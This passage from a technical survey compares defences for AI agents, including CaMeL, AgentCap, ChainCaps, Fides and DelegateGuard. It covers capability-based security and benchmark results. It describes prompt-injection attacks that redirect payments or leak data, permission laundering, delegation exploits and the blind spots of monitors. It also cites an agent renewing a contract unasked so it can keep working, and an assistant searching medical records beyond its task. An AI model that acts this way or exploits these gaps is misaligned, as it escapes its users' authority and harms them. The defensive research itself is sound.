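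On 200 AgentDojo cases with Qwen3-max, ToolFence raised the average time from 6.3 to 10.3 seconds. CaMeL, which runs the agent's plan as a program and tracks the data it uses, averaged 81.7 seconds in the same test.

### Learning rules from observed behaviour

A company could also derive its rules from records of what an agent normally does. *AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that monitors an agent during a *staging* period, when people use the agent for ordinary work. The system then generalises from the tool-call arguments it has observed. If the agent has emailed many colleagues, for example, a policy might allow any address at the company's domain.

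AgentGuardian also records the order of tool calls in a graph. The graph links `read_file` to `send_email` if the agent called `send_email` directly after `read_file` in at least one normal run. Once the agent is in use, AgentGuardian checks each call against the learned policy and can stop the agent when it leaves the known paths.

This saves people from listing every acceptable argument, but it treats past behaviour as permission. Abaev and colleagues assume that nobody misleads the agent during staging. If staff were already emailing customer lists to a personal account, the system could learn to treat that as normal. It could also block legitimate work that did not come up during staging, such as a year-end report, and administrators may exclude rare inputs because they look suspicious.

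The graph may permit sequences that nobody observed. Suppose one normal task exports payroll data to a temporary file, and another writes a temporary file and emails it. If the graph links only neighbouring steps, an agent could follow the links from the payroll export to the email. A company would then have to rely on the rules about arguments to catch the leak. Abaev and colleagues give a very similar leak as an example of the attacks they want to prevent.

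### A valid credential and an authorised action

A valid credential lets an agent into a business system, but it doesn't establish which actions the company has authorised there. This distinction, from OpenAI's guide, applies to all these systems. In the guide's example, an invoice-processing agent notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that the agent can keep working. The vendor and amount may be within the agent's limits, but renewing means entering into a contract, which nobody asked it to do.

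A Progent rule that allows payments below a certain amount to approved vendors would let the renewal through. ToolFence would probably stop it at first, because the user's request to process invoices doesn't mention a renewal. But the agent could then request a new permission, and the reviewing model might accept its argument that invoice processing depends on the subscription. OpenAI recommends independent approval for such a commitment and advises never relying on a model's review alone to prevent an effect that must not happen automatically.

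### Tool rules and action types

With an ontology, the company could define paying an invoice and renewing a contract as separate action types and give the agent only the first. Paying an invoice could require an approved invoice object with a matching purchase order. The agent could then use this action for the renewal only if someone had already approved an invoice for it.

An ontology can't control an agent's actions until someone has modeled the invoices, purchase orders and contracts involved. Tool rules need much less preparation. Shi and colleagues say that adding Progent to an existing agent takes about ten lines of code. *Cedar Authorization*, part of the documentation for the Strands Agents toolkit, shows a one-line rule that lets an agent send four emails and blocks the fifth. The toolkit generates the schema for such rules from the tool definitions, so a developer can start without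 describing the business.

A tool rule refers to a particular tool and its parameters, so someone has to revise it when a supplier renames a parameter or the company adds a second payment tool. The rule also restricts only agents whose calls pass through the software that checks it, whereas submission criteria apply to everyone who uses the action type, including staff and other agents.

The earlier refund example shows how the checks differ. Suppose a general Progent rule allows refunds up to $200. ToolFence takes the order number from the customer's message and the amount from the order's price. The action type requires a paid order and a refund no larger than the payment. Order 4471 cost $180. Order 4502 cost $60 and is still unpaid.

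| Customer asks about | Agent requests | Progent rule | ToolFence | Action type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4471 | `IssueRefund(4471, 195)` | Allowed | Refused: the price is $180 | Refused: the customer paid $180 |
| 4471 | `IssueRefund(4417, 180)` | Allowed | Refused: the customer named 4471 | Allowed |
| 4502 | `IssueRefund(4502, 60)` | Allowed | Allowed | Refused: the order is unpaid |

Progent could also catch the wrong order if a model wrote a rule for this task that allowed only order number 4471. Permissions tied to a task can prevent a mistake that the action type cannot detect, provided the customer gave the right number. They work less well against a dishonest customer, because both Progent and ToolFence treat the user's request as trustworthy. The action type checks the shop's payment records regardless of what the customer wrote.

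A company can use both tool permissions and an ontology. With Palantir's Ontology MCP, for example, a developer could attach a task-specific rule to the tool for the refund action. The rule would compare the order number with the customer's message, and the action's submission criteria would then check that the order had been paid.

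## CaMeL and capability-based security

Under Progent and ToolFence, an agent's credential may work for any payment, so software must check each payment against a rule. *Capability-based security* limits the credential itself. Each program holds only the powers its task needs, in a form it cannot forge. The best-known argument for this approach comes from an accident at a computer company in the 1970s.

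### The compiler and the billing file

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run the compiler and name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics on language feature usage in a file called STAT. To let it write to that file, staff gave it a licence to write to any file in its directory, SYSX.

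The company's billing records were in the same directory, in a file called BILL. A user learned the name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The operating system checked the compiler's rights, found the licence and allowed the write, which destroyed the billing records.

Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it had authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, and no way to specify which one to use. The obvious fixes did not work well. The compiler could refuse to write debugging output to SYSX, but some users might have a good reason to put a file there. A list of forbidden files would need updating whenever someone added a sensitive one. Tymshare then let programs choose between their two authorities, but some programs needed more than two.

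Hardy left it as an exercise to show that access lists don't solve the problem. Suppose every file has its own access list. An administrator can leave the compiler off the list for BILL, which protects the billing records. But the compiler has to be on the list for STAT, so a user can name STAT as the debugging file and destroy the statistics. The list records that the compiler may write to STAT, but not who chose the file or why. Checking the user's rights instead would stop the attack, but then the compiler couldn't record its statistics.

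A *capability* is an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and grants authority to use it. In a capability system, the compiler would hold a capability for STAT and use it only for statistics. A user who wanted debugging output would pass the compiler a capability for a file instead of a file name, and a user without a capability for BILL would have none to pass. University of Texas lecture slides, also called *The Confused Deputy*, show a similar arrangement on Unix. A separate launcher program with limited rights opens the debugging file and passes the open file to the compiler, which receives no file name.

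An AI agent with a company's credentials is in the same position as the compiler. Anyone can write an order or account number in an email, and the agent's credentials give it the authority to act on that order or account.

### Ambient authority, delegation and attenuation

*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) uses the term *ambient authority* for authority that a program exercises without selecting it. An agent logged in to a bank has ambient authority over the account, because when it requests a payment, the bank applies whatever rights the login carries. In a system without ambient authority, the agent would have to present a specific capability with each request. It could then keep a capability received from the user separate from one received for another purpose.

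*Delegation* means giving a capability to another program. Miller and colleagues defend *object-capability* systems, in which capabilities are references between software objects. In these systems, Alice can give Bob access to Carol only if Alice already has access to both. A company can therefore stop an agent from passing its capabilities to an outside program by giving the agent no connection to that program.

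*Attenuation* means passing on less authority than one holds. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) describes a system in which an agent reaches files through an unforgeable token for a directory. The agent can derive a token for one file in that directory and give it to a sub-agent, but it cannot derive a token for anything outside the directory. The function that reads files accepts only tokens, so an agent cannot reach another file by writing out its path. If an attacker plants an instruction to read the system's password file, the agent cannot write a valid program that does so.

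### Objections to capabilities

Some critics regard access lists and capabilities as two ways of storing the same information. In the access matrix that Harrison and colleagues used, an access list is a column and a program's set of capabilities is a row. Miller and colleagues reply that the matrix omits how rights change over time and how programs refer to resources. With access lists, programs need names that are separate from authority, which made the attack on the compiler possible. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk, 2016) confirmed the difference formally. In its small programming language, access control allows everything that capabilities allow and some programs that capabilities block.

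Another objection is that nobody can control where capabilities spread. Boebert argued in 1984 that a program with low clearance could store its permission to write to an unclassified file inside that file. A program with high clearance could then read the permission and use it to write secrets to the file. Miller and colleagues point out that this attack works only if programs can send capabilities wherever they can send data. Most capability systems keep capabilities separate from data, and a formal proof shows that such systems can confine both.

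Language models make this separation harder because they work in text. If a capability is a string in the model's context, a planted instruction could get the agent to copy it into an email, so software outside the model needs to hold the real capability. *CapSeal* (2026) does this with credentials, which the agent can use through that software but never receives.

Revocation is also less direct than with an access list, where an administrator can delete a name. Alice cannot take back a capability once Bob has it. If she wants to be able to revoke his access, she has to set up a *forwarder* before granting it. This is a small program that passes Bob's requests on to Carol and that Alice can turn off. She gives Bob a capability for the forwarder, and when she turns it off, his capability stops working, as does any copy he gave to someone else. Redell described this method in 1974. An auditor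 who wants to know everyone who can reach a file may still prefer an access list, which has all the names in one place.

Rajani and colleagues found a more serious limit. Capabilities stop an attacker from choosing a resource it has no right to use, but the attacker may still influence what the deputy does with a resource the deputy legitimately holds. Suppose a shop's agent has a capability to refund only order 4471. It cannot refund order 4417 by mistake, but a planted message could still cause it to refund too much on 4471.

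Rajani and colleagues proved that tracking where every value came from prevents all confused deputy attacks in their language. The tracking has to include indirect influence, as when an attacker's value determines which of two steps the program takes.

### How CaMeL runs a request

CaMeL ("Capabilities for Machine Learning") tracks where values come from in this way for AI agents. Debenedetti and colleagues, the team behind AgentDojo, published it with Google DeepMind in 2025. It extends a design by the programmer Simon Willison, who explains the changes in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025).

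Suppose a user writes, "Pay $100 to the company in march-bill.txt." CaMeL turns the request into a program like this:

```
bill = read_file("march-bill.txt")
account = ask_quarantined_model("Find the payee's account number", bill)
send_money(recipient=account, amount=100)
```

1. The *privileged model* writes the program in a restricted form of Python. It sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but never the bill.
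2. The *interpreter*, ordinary software that runs the program, reads the file and stores its contents in the variable `bill`.
3. The *quarantined model* reads the bill and returns an account number. It has no access to tools.
4. The interpreter labels the account number. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain, a label records a value's *sources* and the *readers* who may receive it. The account number came from the bill, so its label reflects the bill's.
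5. Before the payment runs, a *policy* written in Python examines the tool, its arguments and their labels, and allows or denies the call.

An instruction planted in the bill cannot add a second payment, because the privileged model wrote the program before anything read the bill. It could still make the quarantined model return the attacker's account number. Willison's original design had the two models but no labels, so it would have paid the attacker. A CaMeL policy can require the recipient to come from a trusted source, and otherwise refuse the payment or ask the user. A policy can also use the list of readers to stop an agent from emailing a confidential document to someone who isn't allowed to read it.

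Even when nobody attacks, the policy blocks the payment the user asked for, because the company's real account number also comes from the bill and has the same label as a forged one.

### CaMeL's security and utility

The first version of the CaMeL paper reported that the system completed 67% of AgentDojo's tasks, and Tallam and Miller (2025) cite this figure in *Operationalizing CaMeL*. A revised version reported 77%, compared with 84% for an agent with no defence. Other researchers have since measured a much larger drop in task completion.

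In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL, with its policies on and off, on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each. Some attacked runs did not finish, so the totals in the last column differ.

| Model | Policies | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Off | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| GPT-5.2 | On | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
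| MiMo-v2.5 | Off | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | On | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |

Turning the policies on nearly halved the number of completed tasks and stopped the few attacks that had succeeded without them. In this test, most of the protection came from writing the program before reading untrusted text. In about two-thirds of the task-attack pairs, the attack needed a step that would never appear in a program for the user's task. The test probably understates the value of the policies, since an attacker who knew about CaMeL would focus on corrupting values such as the account number.

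Writing the program first can also fail. In one task, the user asked the agent to follow the instructions in a file. The privileged model wrote a program that could call any of several tools depending on the file's contents, so whoever wrote the file could choose the tool. The policies blocked the resulting attacks.

*SecureClaw* (2026) reports a similar trade-off on all of AgentDojo. CaMeL let through none of the 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, while Progent let through 24 and completed 59. The SecureClaw team was comparing CaMeL with its own system and had to adapt CaMeL to its test setup, which may explain part of the gap. But Garby and colleagues' tests also show a large loss, and CaMeL was by far the slower system in the ToolFence team's timing test. A company would probably find it hard to use CaMeL with strict policies for work that depends on acting on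 what documents say, such as paying invoices.

Garby and colleagues tried to recover some of this utility in their own agent, Randori. Before it reads any untrusted data, the model that writes the program can mark values as acceptable, such as an account number from a file the user named. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 36 of 48 banking runs. Across three models, it resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks. In both failures, the user had asked the agent to follow the payment instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. As in ToolFence's failures, the account number came from a permitted source.

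### Where CaMeL's tracking stops

Garby and colleagues also found flaws in how CaMeL tracks data. For example, if a program leaves a value unchanged because of a secret, anyone who sees the value can infer something about the secret. CaMeL could still label the value as public, because it updates labels only for steps that the program runs. It also loses track of some influences when a program fails and the privileged model writes another. Garby and colleagues gave a machine-checked proof that their own system excludes this class of error.

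Delegation creates a larger gap. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) showed that when one CaMeL agent passes a task to another, untrusted data inside the message can reach the second agent as a trusted request. The attacker can then control what the second agent does, even though both agents follow CaMeL's rules. The paper's revised version of CaMeL sends instructions and data through separate channels, much as capability systems separate capabilities from data.

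CaMeL also checks its policies one call at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team that must close or escalate every incident ticket before it finishes. A check on a single call cannot establish that every ticket will be handled. Their extension examines the whole program before it runs and asks the model to repair it if it could leave a ticket open. ChainCaps instead handles series of calls by attaching budgets to data.

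### Labels on data and powers held by programs

CaMeL's "capabilities" are labels on values, which differ from the capabilities in Hardy's account. A classical capability gives its holder the power to do something, but CaMeL's interpreter can already call every tool, so the labels grant no power. Policies use them to determine which calls to block. With CaMeL's method, the Tymshare compiler would have kept its licence for the whole directory, and a policy would have blocked the write because the filename came from a user.

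*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies classical capabilities to agents. In its system, TACIT, the agent writes programs in Scala, and the compiler rejects any program that uses a capability it does not have. For example, a program might receive a capability for one directory that lasts only for a few lines of code. The compiler also rejects any attempt to save that capability for use after those lines.

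Secret text reaches the program inside a wrapper. The agent can apply a function to the text only if that function holds no capabilities. Such a function can shorten the text, for example, but cannot write it to a file or send it over the network. The result stays in the wrapper.

Odersky and colleagues tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax M2.5, using planted instructions and users who asked for secrets directly. With the wrapper, no secret appeared in the agent's output in any of the 131 trials per model. Without it, secrets appeared in 2 trials with Claude and 11 with MiniMax.

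TACIT did not make agents noticeably worse. On the customer-service tasks of τ²-bench, success rates rose by 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points across three models, while MiniMax's rate on a bug-fixing test fell from 43.3% to 41.7%. These tests mainly measured whether agents could write typed Scala programs, and strict limits on what the programs may do could reduce performance more. TACIT also has little control over an outside program once the agent has permission to run it, and it does not stop an agent from making a permitted but mistaken change.

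### Agent frameworks and AgentCap

Many agents have neither kind of protection by default. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined the public code of LangChain/LangGraph and LlamaIndex, which developers use to build agents, and of Stripe's toolkit for agents that handle payments. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent can use. None of them checks whether the values in a call are authorised before the call runs, unless the developer adds that check. A payment to an attacker's account can therefore pass if the account number has the right format. The paper calls the choice of tools "capability gating", which is a third meaning of "capability".

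A companion test of 27 models measured how often they attempted an unauthorised action when a planted instruction presented it as part of the task. Cheaper models attempted it 60% of the time on average and leading models 19%. No money could move in the test environment.

Mellafe Zuvic's own control, ScopeGate, checks each call against lists and limits written by the operator. It blocked all 48 prepared attacks and all 29 unauthorised calls from a model that could adapt to its refusals. Even a check in ordinary code can fail on an input that its author did not consider. An early version of ScopeGate rejected amounts above the limit but let through the special value NaN ("not a number"), because testing whether NaN is greater than the limit returns false.

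*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) adds something closer to classical capabilities. A wrapper receives every tool call the agent proposes and requests a signed token from a policy engine. A separate gateway runs the call only if the token is valid. In the example policy for a bank, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and works once. The agent must first have permission to check the balance, and the recipient cannot come solely from an untrusted source.

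An agent can delegate its token to a sub-agent if the policy allows it. The new token covers the same action and resource. Its lifetime and number of uses cannot exceed the original's, and the number of further delegations allowed must fall with each step. AgentCap also ties each token to one agent and session, so if an agent copied its token into an email, the recipient could not use it.

These tokens still differ from Hardy's capabilities because AgentCap's wrapper requests a new token for whatever the model proposes, whereas Hardy's compiler could use only what someone had already given it. A deceived agent therefore gets a token whenever its request satisfies the policy. The bank token also covers transfers in general, without naming an account, so the check on the recipient's origin provides most of the protection against a forged bill.

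With GPT-5.4, AgentCap stopped every attack in AgentDojo and in InjecAgent, another benchmark of planted instructions. Across the models and benchmarks tested, utility under attack stayed within 4.2 percentage points of that of agents without AgentCap. Garby and colleagues measured a much larger loss of utility for CaMeL. But Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran each test only once, and they wrote the policies for the benchmark's own tools and tasks. A company would have to write policies for tasks it could not fully predict.

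AgentCap's audit record is more useful than Palantir's action log for investigating attacks. The same code makes each decision and records it, including refusals and their reasons. Each token references its approval record. Refusals also lower the agent's trust score. By default, an agent loses permission to make changes after two suspicious events in a row, and all its permissions after three. This limits an agent that keeps trying requests until one passes, but an attacker could perhaps disable a useful agent by tricking it into three forbidden requests.

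### Action types as capabilities

Palantir's action types have some features of capabilities. The airline's action for reassigning an aircraft lets a flight controller who otherwise has only read access change flight records in one narrow way. However, the authority to do so comes from the user's account.

| | Classical capability | CaMeL label | AgentCap token | Palantir action type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
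| What it applies to | A particular resource | A value in a program | An action on a resource | A kind of change to any eligible object |
| Is holding it enough to act? | Yes | No, it grants no power | No, the agent and session must match | No, the user must meet the criteria |
| Can an agent pass on a narrower version? | Yes | No | Yes, if the policy allows it | No, a builder has to create one |

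Suppose a flight controller asks an agent to change the aircraft on flight 212, and the agent then reads a planted message with an instruction to change flight 305 as well. Both requests can meet the submission criteria, because the controller could have made either one. The number 305 only names a flight, just as BILL only names a file in "The Confused Deputy", and the authority to change the flight comes from the controller's account.

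The action type is more like the compiler than a capability. It can edit flights that the caller cannot edit directly, and it edits whichever flight the caller names. Its submission criteria check requests more carefully than the compiler does, but they do not test whose instructions the agent is following.

A developer could build something closer to a capability on top of the action type. When the controller clicks on flight 212, the application could give the agent permission to reassign that flight once. If the agent then tried to change flight 305, the request would fail, even though the controller is allowed to change that flight. The click lets the controller choose the flight and grant the authority in the same step. If the controller typed the request instead and a model worked out which flight was meant, the permission would be only as reliable as the model's interpretation.

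The agent would still choose the aircraft for flight 212, and a planted message could influence that choice. The developer could have the controller select the aircraft too, but the agent would then have little left to decide.

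## ChainCaps and DelegateGuard: permitted steps that add up to a forbidden result

A permission for one flight or one payment limits a single call, but an agent can carry data from one permitted call into the next. Suppose a manager asks an agent to compare the company's pay with the rest of the industry. The agent reads the salary spreadsheet, fetches public pay figures from the web, summarises both and emails the summary to a distribution list. Each call passes its own check because the company allows the agent to read the spreadsheet and send email, but some people on the list should not see the salaries.

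*ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls this *permission laundering*. It can happen without an attacker, as it does here, but attackers can also exploit chains of tools. *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) confirmed 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of 20 popular open-source agent applications, and 302 of those vulnerabilities required more than one tool.

### Information-flow control

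*Information-flow control*, a method from the 1970s that CaMeL also uses, addresses this problem. Labels follow data through a system, and software checks them at each *sink*, a place where data leaves the system or has an effect, such as an outgoing email.

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example in which an agent answers Alex's email. Priya has sent Alex the quarterly sales figures. Marco has also written to Alex, and he isn't authorised to see the figures yet. Once the agent has read both emails, its reply may draw on either, so only people who may read both can receive it:

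{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

The agent therefore cannot send the reply to Marco on its own. If Priya had copied Marco into her email, the result would be {Alex, Marco} and the agent could send the reply. This example builds on Fides, a system developed at Microsoft that *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes.

### How ChainCaps limits the salary summary

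ChainCaps applies a similar rule to destinations. Each value has a *budget*, the set of sinks it may still reach. Each entry pairs an operation with a scope, such as sending email to the HR department or writing files in one folder. ChainCaps runs as a proxy between the agent and its MCP servers, so it works with agents that decide each step as they go. CaMeL needs a model to write a program first.

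Someone has to write a *manifest* for each tool. It states the initial budget of any data the tool reads, the sinks the tool can use, and a limit on the budget of its output. When a tool *t* turns the inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₖ into an output *y*, the proxy computes

B(*y*) = Pass(*t*) ∩ B(*x*₁) ∩ … ∩ B(*x*ₖ),

where B is a value's budget and Pass(*t*) is the tool's own limit.

Suppose the company lets the agent display salaries to the manager or email them to HR. The public figures can go to anyone, and the summarising tool allows its output to be displayed or emailed to anyone. The summary's budget is then

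{display, email anyone} ∩ {display, email HR} ∩ {display, email anyone} = {display, email HR}.

The manager can read the summary and the agent can email it to HR, but the proxy blocks the email to the distribution list. Translating or rewording the summary first would not get it through, because another tool can shrink the budget but not enlarge it.

The proxy cannot determine which parts of the model's context influenced a particular sentence. It therefore keeps one budget for the whole context, narrows it whenever the model reads something more restricted, and applies it to whatever the model writes next. A company can permit an exception with a signed, single-use token that covers one request and the data it draws on.

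Jiang and colleagues prove a *non-amplification theorem*: if ChainCaps permits a call without an exception, every source that contributed to the call's arguments had the call's sink in its initial budget. Each source starts with its initial budget, and an intersection can remove sinks but never add them, so a value's budget always lies within the initial budget of every source behind it. The proxy permits a call only if the sink is in the budget of every contributing value, so the sink must also have been in every source's initial budget.

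The theorem assumes that the manifests are correct and that the proxy observes all relevant data flows. It covers only where data goes. The earlier agent that lowered an alert's priority and then closed the alert sent no restricted data anywhere, so ChainCaps would not stop it.

### The ChainCaps experiment

Jiang and colleagues tested ChainCaps on 82 tasks with five models from three providers, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1. Fifty-six tasks included an attack meant to get restricted data to a forbidden sink or use it to authorise an action there. The other 26 were legitimate tasks, such as writing reports and updating records. Each model attempted every task three times with ChainCaps and three times without it.

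With the proxy, attack success fell from 25–68%, depending on the model, to 0–4.8%. Agents completed 96–100% of the legitimate tasks, compared with 100% without the proxy, which added a median of 0.13 milliseconds per call. The researchers chose tasks that would provoke this kind of failure, so ordinary office work would probably produce far fewer leaks even without the proxy. All five models are now old, but the check does not depend on the model.

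The ChainCaps paper also compares ChainCaps with a simplified version of Fides on recorded runs. On GPT-5.1's runs, ChainCaps blocked 59.5% of the attacks and the simplified Fides blocked 16.1%. The simplified version used one sensitivity label per value, which cannot easily express "HR may receive this by email but nobody may post it to the web". With *m* kinds of sink, a single label would need 2<sup>*m*</sup> possible values to cover every combination, while a budget needs only *m* yes-or-no entries. However, Costa and colleagues had already described labels made of sets of readers, which combine by intersection. The comparison supports using sets, but it doesn't show that ChainCaps is better than the full Fides system.

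### The work of describing tools

Manifest quality made more difference than anything else Jiang and colleagues measured. In a separate test, they kept the software the same and changed who wrote the tool descriptions or how they were written.

| Manifests | Attacks blocked | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Written by experts | 100% | 100% |
| Written with a checklist | 90.9% | 100% |
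| Naive | 27.3% | 50% |

The naive manifests let most attacks through and blocked half of the legitimate work. A company that installs such a proxy and fills in the descriptions quickly could get the inconvenience of a strict control with little of the protection. The checklist result is more encouraging because it suggests that ordinary staff could do much of the work of filling in the descriptions if they had good guidance.

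Even a 90% blocking rate can hide a serious problem, as Karunanithi (2026), in *Per-Attack Blocking Hides Catalog Vulnerability*, showed using the ChainCaps software. An attacker needs only one confidential source with a wrong description. If each of *M* descriptions has an independent probability *p* of being wrong, the chance of at least one opening is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*M*</sup>.

When 8% of tool descriptions are wrong, the software blocks about 92% of attacks, regardless of the number of tools. But in Karunanithi's simulations, where 30% of the tools read confidential data, 22% of 10-tool collections had an opening for an attack, compared with 99% of 200-tool collections. To keep the risk for 200 tools below 5%, fewer than one description in a thousand could be wrong.

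Real mistakes are less independent than this, because an author who misunderstands one tool tends to misunderstand others. Karunanithi had 15 models write manifests for 114 real tools from GitHub, Sentry and two other services. When the models were given only the tools' descriptions, their manifests blocked 89% of attacks on average, but nine of the 15 sets still had an opening. When the models were also given the organisation's policy, six sets had an opening.

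Most of the models were small, and the stronger ones did much better. When given the policy, three recent Claude models wrongly allowed data onto the open network only once in 279 decisions, though that one error was enough to leave an opening. A company could reasonably have a strong model draft its manifests and then test every confidential source against every kind of sink. Testing only web requests would miss a source that the agent was wrongly allowed to email.

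The same arithmetic applies to ontologies, because each object type has its own access settings and one careless setting can let an agent bypass many careful ones. Each new system can also require a lot of work. In Microsoft's prototype, someone has to define the output structure, write a function that assigns labels, and write or choose a policy for every tool on a newly connected server.

Defaults matter when somebody forgets to label a tool. According to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), the experimental version of Fides in its Agent Framework treats data from an unlabelled tool as trusted and public. ChainCaps blocks a tool if keywords in its name and description suggest that it is an unknown sink. In a test, this keyword matching found every real sink but also flagged many harmless tools.

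### Legitimate work that ChainCaps blocks

Suppose the manager reads the salary summary, then asks the same agent to email the distribution list about Friday's lunch. The agent's context still contains salaries, so its budget still excludes the list, and the proxy blocks the email even though it is only about lunch.

ChainCaps wrongly blocked 45% of a set of hard legitimate tasks. Resetting the context budget at the start of each new task reduced this to 20%. The high completion rates in the main experiment therefore came from easier work. Resetting the budget is safe only if the agent keeps nothing from earlier tasks. If it still remembers the salaries, the new budget will allow too much.

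Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) studied this problem, known as *label creep*, in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. They simulated groups of agents without running any models. Sensitive labels spread less when a few agents handled all the sensitive tools, or when agents could pass data directly to each other. No arrangement stopped the spread completely. Gregory and colleagues conclude that companies also need safe ways to remove labels.

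Fides reduces the problem by storing restricted results in variables. The model can pass a variable to another tool without reading its contents, so the context stays unrestricted. With security policies on and GPT-4o as the model, Fides completed 8% more AgentDojo tasks on average than a basic agent with the same kind of labels.

### Data the proxy cannot follow

Most kinds of attack failed completely against ChainCaps, but some data still leaked through channels the proxy didn't monitor. An agent might write salaries into a script that another program runs later, or pass them between commands in a command shell. The proxy detects that the agent has started the shell but doesn't track what each command does with the data. Stopping these leaks would require controls in the operating system or the network.

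ChainCaps also doesn't cover information hidden in a model's internal state or in signals such as timing. An outsider may learn something by seeing which calls an agent makes, even if none of them contains restricted data. Fides has the same limit, which Costa and colleagues accepted because closing this channel would require blocking almost every outside call after the agent had read something confidential.

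### How DelegateGuard narrows authority

An agent may also hand part of its work to another agent. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that summarises a confidential contract and asks a second agent to format the summary. The contract contains an attacker's hidden instruction to send its restrictive clauses to an outside web address. If the formatting agent has all of the first agent's access, it may be able to comply.

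DelegateGuard gives each agent a *grant*, stored in software outside the model. The grant specifies its holder and purpose, the labels of the data it covers, the permitted operations and sinks, and how many more times the work can be delegated. When one agent delegates to another, the new grant can only keep or narrow the purpose, labels, operations and sinks, and it must allow fewer further delegations. This narrowing is known as attenuation in capability-based security. DelegateGuard's grants can narrow more than AgentCap's delegated tokens, which keep the same action and resource.

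The formatting agent's grant lets it transform the text and return it to the user. The software blocks the agent from sending anything to the outside address or creating a helper that can reach it. If the user cancels the task, every grant derived from the original stops working, so a helper that starts late cannot use the old permissions. The software logs each decision, with a reason for each refusal, which would help an auditor find out what a compromised agent had tried to do.

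### When the permitted recipient is public

Narrowing an agent's authority cannot stop a leak through an output channel that the task requires. In one of Tran-Truong and colleagues' test workflows, an agent reviews code that contains an undisclosed security flaw and posts a public comment. The agent needs permission to post the comment, but it could use that permission to publish the details of the flaw.

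Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that this weakness affects any monitor that ignores the content and quantity of what an agent sends:

1. Suppose the monitor permits a harmless comment, based on the holder, purpose, labels, operation, sink and chain of grants.
2. Replace the harmless text with a secret, and keep everything else the same.
3. The monitor receives the same information as before, so it must make the same decision and permit the comment.
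4. Anyone who can read the sink now has the secret.

The proof assumes that both comments carry the same labels. If software reliably attached labels to the data, a monitor could still block a secret when the grant excluded its label. The proof therefore applies most directly when the task needs permission to use the sensitive data, as the code review does, or when a compromised agent can declare the wrong label.

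A monitor can avoid the result by examining what the agent sends or limiting how much it can send. Typed parameters can help limit the amount. Fides records whether a value is free text, a choice from a fixed list or a yes-or-no answer, and a policy can be more permissive when a value can carry little information. If a review action accepted only one of four severity ratings, each call could reveal at most two bits. An agent could still leak more by making many calls, and a severity rating would be a poor substitute for a useful review.

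### What the DelegateGuard tests found

Tran-Truong and colleagues first ran 45 attacks that requested something outside the grant, and DelegateGuard blocked them all. This result mostly confirms that the software follows its own rules. They then ran 26 attacks, some of which tried to misuse permitted access, and compared DelegateGuard with simpler controls. Two further tests checked whether an agent could act after the user had cancelled the task, and whether it could send the wrong data to a permitted destination.

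| Control | Leaks in 26 attacks | Legitimate tasks blocked, of 5 | Actions allowed after cancellation, of 5 | Wrong data allowed to a permitted sink, of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| List of permitted sinks | 3 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Simple data labels | 3 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Monitor that searches output for the secret | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| DelegateGuard | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A simple list of permitted sinks prevented as many leaks as DelegateGuard did in the main set of attacks. DelegateGuard did better at handling cancelled tasks and data outside the grant. The output monitor stopped every leak, but it couldn't distinguish a leak from a legitimate message containing the same confidential text, so it blocked four of the five ordinary tasks.

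All three of DelegateGuard's leaks came from the code review. When a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, ran the workflows over several turns, DelegateGuard reduced leaks from 38 of 45 attacked runs to nine, again all through the code review's public comment, and the agents completed all 45 legitimate runs. The test used only five workflows, mostly built from templates, but the proof shows why a better model or more careful delegation would not remove this gap in the monitor.

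DelegateGuard depends on the original grant, much as ChainCaps depends on its manifests. When the researchers added one outside web address to the grant for convenience, 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded.

### Permitted actions taken for the wrong purpose

The public comment is one case of a wider problem. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines *capability misuse* as an agent using a legitimate power in an unauthorised context or for an unauthorised purpose. In its example, a user asks a cooking assistant for recipes, and the assistant searches the user's medical records for dietary restrictions. The assistant has permission to query the database and is still trying to suggest recipes.

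DelegateGuard's grants include a purpose, but the agent itself states the purpose of each action in a short piece of text. The software can check that "format the contract summary" falls within "summarise the contract", but not that the agent is really formatting the summary. In the tests, false purposes gained attackers nothing because the limits on data and sinks still applied. Those limits would not stop an agent from pursuing an unauthorised purpose that involved the same data and sink as the authorised one.

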